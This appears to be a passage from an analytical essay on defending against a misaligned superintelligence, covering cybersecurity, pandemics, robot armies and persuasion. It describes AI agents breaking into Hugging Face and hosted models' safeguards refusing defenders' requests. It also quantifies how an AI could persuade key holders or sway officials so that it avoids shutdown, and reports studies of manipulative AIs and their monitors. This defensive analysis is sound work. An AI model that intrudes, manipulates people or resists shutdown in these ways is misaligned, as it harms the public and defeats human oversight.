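Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider this old equipment a decisive problem. They argue that AI often favours offence, partly because of "patch lag". Infrastructure can run for years or decades with well-known flaws because operators can't interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. They contrast this with Google's Chrome browser, which gets frequent updates and has little patch lag.

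A simple formula shows how much the delay matters. If people discover *a* serious flaws a year in an organisation's software, and it takes *t* years on average to install a fix for each, the average number of known, open flaws is

*a* × *t*.

Suppose that people discover 20 flaws a year in each of two systems, a browser and a water company's control system. If browser flaws take a week to fix, the browser has fewer than one known but unfixed flaw on average. If the water company takes three years, its system has 60. If AI then makes discovery ten times faster, the browser would have about four and the control system 600. To get back to 60, the water company would have to cut its delay from three years to less than four months.

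Software flaws are already being found faster than developers are fixing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reports that, a month into Project Glasswing, reviewers had confirmed 1,726 of the more than 10,000 candidate flaws as real and 1,094 of those as serious, and developers had patched 97. At that pace, patching the serious ones would take about 11 months, and users would then have to install the patches. A month is early to judge, and the totals are uncertain. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, Anthropic lowered some of its published counts in November because many reports duplicated its other findings.

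Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, comes close to combining the two positions. He writes that many systems can't be patched, that many others never will be, and that finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it, so he expects the short term to be more dangerous. But he thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run, because AI will also get better at writing secure software. Buterin calls his own view more optimistic than the mainstream in cybersecurity, so agreement from Schneier, a veteran security expert, lends it some support.

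Owners of equipment they can't patch can instead put a small, formally verified device in front of it that passes on only permitted commands. An old substation controller would keep all its flaws, but an attacker on the network would have to get past the new device to reach them. This is much cheaper than replacing the controller, though it does nothing against someone who walks into the substation. And if every utility buys the same device, a mistake in its specification would leave them all with the same flaw.

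### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the July break-in from the defenders' side. OpenAI's agents got into part of the platform's internal network. Over a weekend, they carried out many thousands of actions, spread to several groups of computers, and took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets that the public downloads.

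A language model that Hugging Face already used to separate real security alerts from everyday noise helped to detect the break-in, which was revealed by the connections between several signals. Staff closed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed the alert system so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the intruder had benefited from the weekend.

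To find out what had happened, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents pieced together a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, whereas Hugging Face would normally have expected it to take days.

Hugging Face's staff had first tried to investigate using commercial frontier models hosted online, which Bomey and Sabin say were American. The models' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one, but says its experience is not an argument against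 safeguards on hosted models.

At the time, Hugging Face didn't know whose AI had attacked it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed its own models' involvement on 21 July. The defenders' open model was probably weaker than the attacker, since the AI Security Institute estimated that open models were then four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. This supports the idea that understanding an attack takes less ability than carrying it out. That is encouraging for investigation and repair, but less so for prevention, because the intruder had already got in and spread. The defenders also had an intact log, which a superintelligence might have altered, or it might have achieved its goal before Monday.

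The blocked requests may be the more useful lesson for a mutual defence network. If a hospital rents its defensive AI, the AI could start to block its requests in the middle of an attack. If every member of the network rents from the same few companies, all the members could lose their defensive AI at the same time.

### A model that OpenAI calls critical

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is critical if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI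 paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

After further tests, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It also found two previously unknown flaws when OpenAI tested it on V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Chrome. So even Hendrycks and colleagues' example of well-maintained software may have flaws that a better AI could find, and frequent updates help only after the developer learns that a flaw exists.

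OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later. It also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work, as they had at Hugging Face. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for its predecessor. A persistent attacker would therefore sometimes get past these refusals, while a hospital without special access might be refused help analysing its log. Approving defenders before an emergency would reduce such refusals without loosening the safeguards for everyone.

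Early access to a model does not give defenders a head start over the model itself. If Astra or a successor were misaligned, it could begin looking for flaws during its own training, months before any hospital could use it to do the same. Only the attacker would then have a superintelligent bug-finder, and Buterin concedes that the attacker has the advantage in that situation. Proofs are the best defence against it, because a correct proof about a program holds however good the attacker's tools are.

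### The long run and the transition

Buterin is "quite optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term", but he sees the transition to his endgame as the main problem. He said this in a reply, quoted by Crowdfund Insider, that took the opposite side from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI risk. In September 2026, Shapira had given even odds that Bitcoin would lose at least half its value within two years, partly because AI could undermine its security.

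Mutual defence depends on how secure systems are during the transition to safer software and hardware. An attacker that escapes in 2027 will face the software and chips in use in 2027, however secure those of 2040 may be. The rate at which flaws are discovered, *a*, will jump when AI begins to search decades of old code, and will drop again only after developers have repaired or replaced most of that code. In between, the number of open flaws will peak, and the peak will be highest where the time to fix a flaw, *t*, is longest, in places like hospitals and water companies.

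Defenders can take the most urgent systems through the transition first. These are the systems that keep people alive, the defensive AIs, and the channels that carry warnings and fixes. Their critical parts can be small. The seL4 kernel, for example, has 8,700 lines and can keep a computer's other programs apart even when some of them are full of flaws. With the tools of late 2026, proving more programs of that size correct looks affordable, but agreeing on the specifications and replacing the equipment will probably take years.

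The long-run balance between attack and defence also determines how much defenders gain from delay. If Buterin and Schneier are right about that balance, every month that defenders hold out leaves the attacker with fewer ways in. But an attacker that expects its chances to get worse places a lower value on waiting, which lowers *W* in the deterrence formula and makes an early attack more attractive. Hardening the world's computers could therefore provoke an attack while they are still at their most vulnerable, unless the attacker expects its factories and robots to grow faster than the defences improve.

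## Can people be protected from disease and physical force?

An attacker that couldn't break into a hospital's computers could still try to kill the people inside, as Consensus-1 does with disease and drones in *AI 2027*. Buterin answers the disease half of that story with four kinds of protection:

- Cleaner air: ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light remove or kill germs before anyone breathes them in.
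- Early detection: machines read the genetic material in the environment and flag sequences that nobody has seen before.
- Fast notice: people find out within hours that they have an infection, without having to ask for a test.
- Stronger immunity: treatments that local laboratories can make help the body resist many diseases, including new ones.

### An eighteenfold reduction

Epidemiologists describe how easily a disease spreads by its basic reproduction number, *R*₀, the average number of people that one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Protective measures lower it to some smaller number, *R*. One case then leads to *R* new cases, those lead to *R*², and so on. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak grows. If it is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and each person infected at the start leads to an average total of

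1 / (1 − *R*)

cases, counting the first.

Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, fast notice by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5. Early detection isn't in his calculation, because an alarm prevents no infections until people respond to it. The three factors multiply to

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Epidemiologists usually put the *R*₀ of measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, at 12 to 18. Dividing that range by 18 gives 0.67 to 1.0, so Buterin concludes that even measles could no longer spread.

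That leaves almost no margin. He gives the overall reduction as "perhaps 10-20x", and a tenfold reduction would leave measles with an *R* of 1.2 to 1.8, so cases would still grow. A low *R* also doesn't protect the people an attacker infects directly, and an attacker could infect many at once. At an *R* of 0.67, 100,000 initial infections would lead to about 300,000 in total. That would be a catastrophe, but far short of the near-extinction in *AI 2027*. The arithmetic therefore supports the case for survival, and for deterrence if the attacker needs to kill almost everyone.

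### When only some people are protected

All three factors assume that everybody adopts the measures. Suppose instead that each measure reaches only a share *a* of the situations in which the disease would spread. A measure that cuts transmission by a factor *f* where people use it then leaves this fraction of transmission overall:

1 − *a* + *a*/*f*

| Share reached (*a*) | Cleaner air | Fast notice | Immunity | Combined reduction | Measles afterwards |
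|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.67–1.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 11 | 1.1–1.6 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7.4–11 |

Even at 90%, measles keeps spreading. The table also overstates the reduction, because it assumes that each measure reaches situations at random, independently of the other two. In practice, the same rich cities and careful households would probably buy all three. If all three reach the same half of transmission, the other half is unchanged and total transmission falls only by a factor of 1.9.

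The measures can also overlap in what they prevent. Suppose a fifth of transmission happens between people who share a home, where neither cleaner air nor quarantine helps. Each measure might still achieve its full factor alone, but together they would cut transmission by a factor of 4.8 instead of 12, because both mostly prevent the same infections outside the home. The immune factor raises the total to 7.2, which leaves measles at 1.7 to 2.5.

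Less contagious diseases are much easier to stop. Half coverage would bring a disease with an *R*₀ of 2 down to about 0.7. Buterin's measures are therefore a pretty good plan against an ordinary pandemic, but a superintelligence would presumably design a more contagious disease.

### Trials of cleaner air

Randomised trials have found nothing close to a factor of 4. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) gave portable HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, to about half of 91 English care homes. Over a winter, residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections in homes with filters and 1.04 in homes without. The adjusted reduction was 8%, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 36% reduction to a 33% increase.

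Ultraviolet lamps did about as well in four Australian care homes, which switched them on and off in six-week periods. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports that infections were 9% lower with the lamps on, a difference that chance could explain. A second analysis, of the running total of cases over 110 weeks, found a statistically significant reduction of 12%, but it wasn't part of the original plan.

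A Danish trial of far-UVC had promising but inconsistent results. Far-UVC is a type of ultraviolet light that is safe for skin and eyes at permitted doses, so lamps can shine it directly into occupied rooms. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports 88% fewer hospital-treated infections in a home with lamps in its common rooms. A second home, which also had lamps in residents' own rooms, had only 31% fewer, and that reduction could be chance. Extra lamps shouldn't make the protection worse, so something else probably differed between the homes. The trial didn't assign the homes at random, and one member of the team works for the lamp manufacturer. The team calls its results preliminary.

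These disappointing results don't prove that a factor of 4 is impossible, because the doses were often low. Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, compared real purifiers with dummies in 200 American classrooms. The real ones reduced the number of different viruses in the air by about a third, but didn't significantly reduce the chance of high overall exposure. A typical classroom held 247 cubic metres of air, which ventilation replaced 3.3 times an hour. Its four purifiers together cleaned 720 cubic metres an hour, which is worth another 2.9 changes. If virus mixes evenly through the room and leaves only with the air, its concentration falls by a factor of

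(3.3 + 2.9) / 3.3 ≈ 1.9.

Each classroom would need about 14 purifiers to reach Buterin's figure of 4, and few teachers would put up with the noise. Hay and colleagues likewise kept their bedroom filters on the quietest setting and doubt that residents would have accepted stronger ones.

Far-UVC is a more plausible way to achieve this. Kristensen and colleagues cite an experiment on airborne bacteria in which light about as strong as theirs was equivalent to 35 to 184 air changes an hour. Zimmer and Gutman (2026) recount how ultraviolet lamps protected schoolchildren in Philadelphia from a measles epidemic in 1940. Measles travels entirely through the air, but care-home residents also catch infections by touch and at close range, and cleaning the air does little to prevent those.

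American schools bought air purifiers during the Covid pandemic, but came to see them as a noisy nuisance and threw many of them out. ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, is spending $150 million on a programme called BREATHE, whose sensors are meant to switch on lamps, filters or ventilation when they detect a germ. The programme aims to cut respiratory illness by at least 25%, and one team plans to test its system in a military hospital in 2028.

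That team's sensor tests for the genetic sequences of up to 100 known pathogens, so a new disease might not set it off. Giorgio Buonanno, an environmental engineer outside the programme, would rather require buildings to exchange a set amount of air every hour. His case is stronger for an engineered disease, because constant ventilation doesn't depend on detecting the pathogen.

### Spotting a disease that nobody knows

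An ordinary PCR test copies a known piece of genetic material, so it finds only germs that are already known. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, and software then searches it for anything suspicious. Grimm argues in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that the United States currently cannot detect new threats, and that metagenomic sequencing could change that within a few years.

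A network called CASPER already does this with American sewage. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected from 27 sites in two years. A related project sampled aircraft wastewater, because long-distance travellers can quickly carry a new disease around the world. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) notes that detecting viruses can depend less on whose waste scientists test than on how much the other microbes in it obscure the viruses. In 2025, scientists at Lungfish found measles in the wastewater of two states before health authorities had heard of any cases (Lungfish, 2026).

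Measles is easy to recognise, though. The Center for Health Security (2026) imagines a harder case, in which sewage from three big American metropolitan areas contains an unexpected respiratory virus that differs by 15% from known strains of influenza. An AI flags it as possibly new. Somebody then has to decide whether to close schools, even though the finding may turn out to be a false alarm. The Center says early warning could become "an expensive data generator" without agreed rules and enough staff to respond.

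Better sensors also buy less time than one might expect. If each round of infection multiplies the number of cases by *R*, a sensor that is ten times as sensitive raises the alarm earlier by

ln 10 / ln *R*

rounds. That is 2.1 rounds when *R* is 3, but only 0.85 when it is 15. Cleaner air makes every sensor more useful, because it slows the disease that the sensor is trying to catch.

Detection works best against the kind of attack in *AI 2027*, in which the disease has to infect almost everyone silently before it does any harm. If the disease is detected when 1% of people have it, the attacker can strike early and miss the other 99%, or wait while the defenders respond. Neither option guarantees complete victory, and Buterin hopes the risk of partial failure will deter the attacker. But with sensors at only 27 sites in one country, a disease could spread a long way before it reached one.

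### Knowing about an infection, and resisting it

Buterin's factor of 3 for fast notice depends on what people do with the news. If an infected person spreads a disease evenly over six days, and stops on learning of the infection, the news has to arrive by the end of the second day to cut transmission threefold. If it arrives after four days, the factor is 1.5. If a third of people can't or won't stay at home, perhaps because they would lose their wages, even an instant test can't cut transmission by more than a factor of 3.

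Hospitals and nursing homes are making tests faster. CIDRAP's *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* describes a randomised trial of on-site PCR machines in 20 nursing homes in Toronto. But nurses still had to notice symptoms before they could test anyone. Buterin wants a device that finds infections in people who feel well. Such a device would also have to recognise the disease, so it might not detect a new one until laboratories had sequenced the pathogen.

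The immune factor is the smallest of the three, but the result for measles depends on it. The other two factors together reduce transmission 12-fold, which leaves measles with a reproduction number of 1.0 to 1.5. Buterin roughly estimates that even a crude boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs would provide a further 1.5-fold reduction. He expects much more in the world of *AI 2027*, including a wearable device that makes and injects protection against any infection in real time.

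Kokotajlo would agree about the device if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Without one, he expects the misaligned ones to sabotage the device. The device would also be dangerous in itself, because it could inject anything into its wearer and its safety would depend on its software. Lamps and filters are cruder, but an attacker that hacks a filter can do little worse than switch it off.

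### Would the protection be ready?

Buterin grants that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but he relies on the second-strongest AI to speed up the work. Viliam, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, guesses that less than 1% of people would be prepared. At 1% coverage, the three measures together would cut transmission by less than 2%. Yudkowsky adds that even Covid didn't lead to massive investment in fast, pre-emptive defences. The discarded purifiers are evidence for this, and so is the American budget proposal for 2026, which according to *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* would have cut $361 million from BARDA, the agency that funds medical defences against new diseases.

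Viliam also expects the attacker to prepare for the attack by making people's precautions look foolish, distracting them with other quarrels, supplying protective equipment with a hidden flaw, and tracking who is protected. Independent laboratories could look for the flaw, and simple measures such as bringing in more outdoor air leave fewer places to hide one. Ridicule and distraction are harder to counter, because people already throw out purifiers without being manipulated.

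Viliam's last point is that an attacker could combine the disease with poison, sabotaged appliances and drones. Buterin's arithmetic covers only the disease. If three attacks each spared a tenth of the people they reached, and struck independently, one person in a thousand would survive, or about eight million worldwide. Combining attacks therefore makes survival much less likely. It weakens the case for deterrence less, because each extra attack needs its own preparations, which somebody might discover, and an attacker that fears exposure may still decide to wait.

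### A separate answer to each weapon

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject the idea that defensive technology could make the spread of powerful AI safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to build the means to halt frontier AI development. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If advanced AI spreads widely, some of the people who get it will be impossible to deter, such as terrorists who are willing to die.
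2. Threats don't work on them, so defenders have to be able to block every weapon that they might use.
3. Some weapons, probably including biological ones, are much easier to make than to stop.
4. Defence alone will therefore fail somewhere.

Michael Nielsen makes a similar point in *ASI existential risk* (2025), citing nuclear weapons as evidence that a fairly simple weapon can be very hard to defend against. He sees no reason why attack and defence should be equally difficult.

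This is a serious objection to Buterin, because the risk of partial failure deters only an attacker with something to lose. A superintelligence that expects its owners to switch it off has not much more to lose than the suicide terrorist. Defenders need a working defence against every weapon such an attacker could use, because one gap may be enough, as in the single-domain argument. If there were ten such weapons and each defence had a 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten defences worked would be about 60%.

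Buterin acknowledges that his disease measures don't cover mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones. He argues that neither could bring the sudden, clean victory in *AI 2027*. That answers the scenario but not Barnett and Scher's argument, because an attacker that can't be deterred may accept a slow, messy victory.

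Their demand is a little easier to meet than it sounds, because one defence can cover a whole class of weapons. Good ventilation, for example, reduces exposure even to airborne germs that nobody has invented yet. Defenders can also stop the attacker from getting the weapon in the first place. Barnett and Scher suggest strong controls on the supply chains for dangerous technologies, and think that monitoring companies that make DNA to order could reduce some biological risks at little cost. They warn that strong controls would need much more government involvement than the light regulation that usually goes with Buterin's approach. Buterin wants to spread technology widely, but his measures against disease are compatible with checks on the few suppliers whose products could kill millions.

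### Robot armies

Air filters would not protect people from soldiers. Kokotajlo expects a real takeover to be messier than the one he wrote, perhaps a war instead of a single strike with disease. He still thinks the attacker would win, because it would be "the superior player" and would also be in a stronger position. In his example, France's unhackable power grid would not stop the robot armies of the United States and China.

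A simple model of combat from the First World War, Lanchester's square law, shows how bad those odds could be. When every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a side's fighting strength is

*q* × *N*²,

where *N* is the number of units and *q* is how effective each one is. If the attacker has ten times as many robots as France, each French robot has to be 100 times as effective just to hold even. If the attacker's army then doubles every year while France's stays the same size, the figure becomes 400 after one year and 1,600 after two. Real wars also involve mountains, fortifications and long supply lines, which all help the defender. But it would take an extraordinary advantage to make up a factor of 1,600, and a secure power grid isn't one.

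Kokotajlo's objection is therefore very strong against any claim that protective measures could defeat the attacker, but weaker against deterrence. France has nuclear weapons, which he doesn't discuss, and could threaten to destroy any factories and data centres the attacker depends on. This threat works only while the attacker can't intercept the missiles or take control of them, and an attacker that spends years building robots may also learn to do both.

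Buterin finds it "intuitively much more clear how to symmetrically defend" against mosquito-sized drones than against disease. He is probably right that defenders could build small drones to hunt small drones. But if stopping each attacking drone takes roughly one defending drone, the side with more factories wins. Symmetrical defence therefore helps defenders who can match the attacker's production, but weaker defenders need a defence that takes fewer resources than the attack.

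The drones also limit what the disease measures can achieve. If cleaner air and faster warnings saved half the population, the drones would have to hunt billions of survivors instead of a few, which would take far longer and give governments time to fight back. But if the survivors had no forces of their own, the measures would only delay the drones.

### Police, soldiers and who supplies them

Buterin's case for protection against force depends on local authorities outside the attacker's control running physical security, including defence against drones. Kokotajlo agrees that protecting people is better than hunting attackers when there is a choice, but says there often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be practical. Local police could do some of both, such as guarding a water plant, shooting down a few drones or searching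 a suspicious laboratory.

Finnveden doubts that AI-run police could match an attacker that already commands a national army, and that doubt seems decisive if the goal is to defeat the attacker. A thousand separate city forces are also weaker than a single force of the same total size, since the army can fight them one at a time. But police could still delay the attacker, which would need more robots and more time to take a thousand cities one by one than if it already commanded every police force. Local forces matter even more before a robot army exists, when the attacker still depends on laboratories, warehouses and human helpers that ordinary officers can reach.

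Finnveden's more ambitious alternative is an army whose units run on AI from several companies, so that units that stayed loyal could fight the ones that didn't. Of all the measures against physical force, it has the best chance of defeating the attacker, but it has to be in place before anyone knows that it is needed.

An army of robots takes years to build and is hard to hide, so in principle it should give defenders their longest warning. In *AI 2027* the warning is useless, because governments see the factories and approve of them, believing that the robots will be theirs.

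## Can people and officials be protected from persuasion?

Governments that trust the robots won't defend themselves against them, and persuasion could undo most other protections too. An attacker that can't break a hospital's encryption may talk an administrator into letting it in, and one that can't get past a power company's monitors may convince an engineer to switch them off. It may also convince most of a country that nobody needs such defences, leaving the country without any.

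### From the AI-box games to large experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, made the fear that an AI could talk its way out of confinement famous with a game he first played in 2002. He played an AI locked in a box and, communicating only by text, tried to get a volunteer gatekeeper to let him out. The gatekeeper won by refusing. By his own account, Yudkowsky won three of five games.

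These AI-box games are very weak evidence that confinement is hopeless, though they helped convince many people in AI safety that it was. The AI player won three games out of five, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what worked. A person played the AI, and each gatekeeper was alone and knew that nothing dangerous would get out.

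In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message did. Giving the model information about the person added less than a point. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, so on that trend a thousandfold increase would add about five. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, though, and a superintelligence might find better methods.

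In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the issues themselves, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. People also gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to AI than after talking to a canvasser.

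The blog post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that political institutions wouldn't withstand an AI that was even slightly more persuasive than people. Its author later doubted that AI would reach that level soon, because evolution has presumably made people good at persuasion, which has long affected who has children. The debating results partly support that doubt. AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached.

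That suggests a simple defence, which is to make AI systems write to officials slowly and briefly. Waiting also helps. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A second vote some months after the first would therefore give a legislature some protection, unless the attacker kept talking to its members in the meantime. Waiting would not help if the attacker persuaded an official to reveal a password, because the attacker needs to obtain it only once.

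### Alice, Bob and the people who hold the key

Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", a way round a security system. Once Alice and Bob protect their secret with a one-time pad, the easiest way for AIvan, the attacking AI, to get it is probably to persuade somebody. But they argue that persuasion is never assured and that every attempt risks discovery. They suggest splitting secrets among several people and requiring several people to approve an action.

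Suppose that Bob's employer splits the key among *n* people, and that AIvan needs every piece. If it has a chance *p* of persuading each person, and persuading one doesn't affect the others, its chance of getting the whole key is

*p*ⁿ.

Nobody has measured *p* for a superintelligence. If it were 30%, AIvan would persuade five out of five people 0.24% of the time. At least one person would almost always refuse, and if half the people who refused reported the attempt, the defenders would hear about it roughly half the time.

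The result depends heavily on the details:

| Arrangement | AIvan's chance of getting the key |
|---|---|
| One person holds it | 30% |
| Five people, and AIvan needs all five | 0.24% |
| Five people, and AIvan needs any three | 16% |
| All five, with a 5% chance that one argument works on everybody | 5.2% |
| All five consult one AI, which AIvan has a 10% chance of controlling | 3.5% |

An organisation might well choose the "any three" arrangement, because otherwise one person's illness could lock everybody out. But it also makes the secret almost 70 times easier to steal.

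Adding people doesn't reduce the chance that AIvan has a universal argument, so such an argument does the same damage as a shared flaw in a layered defence. The figure for a shared AI adviser assumes that each person follows its advice 80% of the time if AIvan controls it.

Uncertainty about the attacker has a similar effect. If AIvan is equally likely to be a brilliant persuader that convinces 90% of people or a poor one that convinces 10%, its average success rate is 50%. Raising 50% to the fifth power suggests a 3% chance of persuading five people out of five, but the real chance is about 30%, because a brilliant persuader would probably convince them all.

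In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat human persuaders in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined, so no obvious type of person is a safe choice to hold a key. But more than half of the people who started out opposed stayed unconvinced. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had hidden goals in conversations about policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, America and India. It changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the effects differed between countries and topics. Choosing key holders with different backgrounds should therefore make their mistakes somewhat more independent. None of these experiments tried to get anyone to betray a secret, which is presumably much harder than changing someone's mind about a policy.

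The people holding the key could also persuade each other. *Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive*, a LessWrong post, assumes that an AI can't persuade Alice in a way that leads her to persuade Bob by the same method. It mentions one possible exception, information that Alice would feel compelled to pass on. A convincing false warning might be an example. The employer could reduce this risk by making each person decide before hearing from the others.

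### An adviser on the user's side

Buterin wants everyone to have a defensive AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have the help of a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". His early example of a defensive AI is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. He also wants a less centralised information system, and welcomes the break-up of the internet into smaller communities.

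Smaller communities would make it harder to mislead everybody through one channel, but also harder to send everybody a genuine warning. They would offer little protection if their members all asked the same chatbot what to believe. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, according to Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

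The adviser can't count on winning the argument just because it is right. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Arguing for the right answer helped only when people were already very confident of their own answer. The adviser may do better to expose what the persuader is doing.

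Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether warnings can protect people from a manipulative AI. In their study, 488 Americans asked an AI for advice without knowing that it had a harmful goal, such as steering them towards risky financial decisions. After the AI's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that it might be manipulative, and from then on they could see which tactics it was using and what hidden motive each might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal than those of people who saw no warnings.

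This result makes the defence look much stronger than it is. Before each reply, the manipulative AI recorded which tactic it planned to use, and the warnings were based on that record, which a real attacker wouldn't provide. When another AI tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, its agreement with two human judges was barely better than chance, though the judges agreed only moderately with each other. Every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would have made people equally suspicious of honest advice.

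A smaller experiment used a separate monitor, as Buterin's proposal would. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model watched conversations in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Three other versions, which explained the tactics beforehand or made people write a response, had no significant effect. Each version had only about 30 users, so the one positive result needs to be replicated.

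Even a modest effect could be valuable when an attacker has to persuade several people. The successful warnings cut compliance by a quarter. If they did the same for each of the five people holding Bob's key, AIvan's chance of persuading all five would fall by about three-quarters, from 0.24% to 0.06%. But the five would need different monitors, because a blind spot in a shared monitor could expose them all.

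An AI adviser also gives the attacker a new target. When Jones and colleagues showed people the correct answer after each conversation, people followed a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time. In another of their experiments, people trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%, and a good record increased trust in AI more than trust in people. Ministers rarely find out within minutes whether advice was correct. Their staff could test the adviser on questions with known answers, but a disloyal adviser could answer those correctly and lie only about an important decision.

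### The people who make the decisions

Buterin accepts that giving everyone an adviser would be very hard within *AI 2027*'s timetable. He argues that if everything important happens within one election cycle, the priority is to protect decision-makers, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers at certain companies. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs. He doesn't say how many decision-makers there are, but a few hundred or a few thousand per country seems plausible.

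Better advice won't be enough if many of these people can do serious damage alone. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and, with good advisers, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of persuading each one. The chance that it persuades at least one is still 63%. If every dangerous action instead needs approval from both members of a fixed pair, the 1,000 people form 500 pairs, and the chance that the attacker persuades both members of at least one pair is only 0.05%. Reducing the number of people with sole control could help more than improving their advisers.

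But requiring everyone's approval makes it easier for an attacker to block a decision. If five officials must all agree to shut down a suspicious AI, and it has a 30% chance of persuading each of them to refuse, it has an 83% chance of staying on. Majority votes are vulnerable too. Had OpenBrain's committee voted 6–4 to shut Agent-4 down, Agent-4 would have needed to persuade only two of the six to switch. With a 30% chance of persuading each, it would have had a 58% chance of succeeding. It would be safer to let any one official pause an AI and to require several to restart it or give it new powers, although an attacker could then trick one official into pausing a defensive AI.

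### Would anyone build the adviser in time?

In July 2025, Yudkowsky asked why no AI already existed to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. The experiments support his view that such defences were late. *AI Watchdog* came out in August 2026, when hundreds of millions of people were already using chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call it, to their knowledge, the first controlled test of defences against this kind of manipulation in live AI conversations. But the basic technique existed before Yudkowsky asked. Jones and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The study was an experiment rather than a product, and it didn't address psychosis, but it suggests that the main obstacle was getting somebody to build and distribute the defence. Governments have a stronger reason to pay for protecting ministers, and Buterin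 notes that companies can already sell protection against scams.

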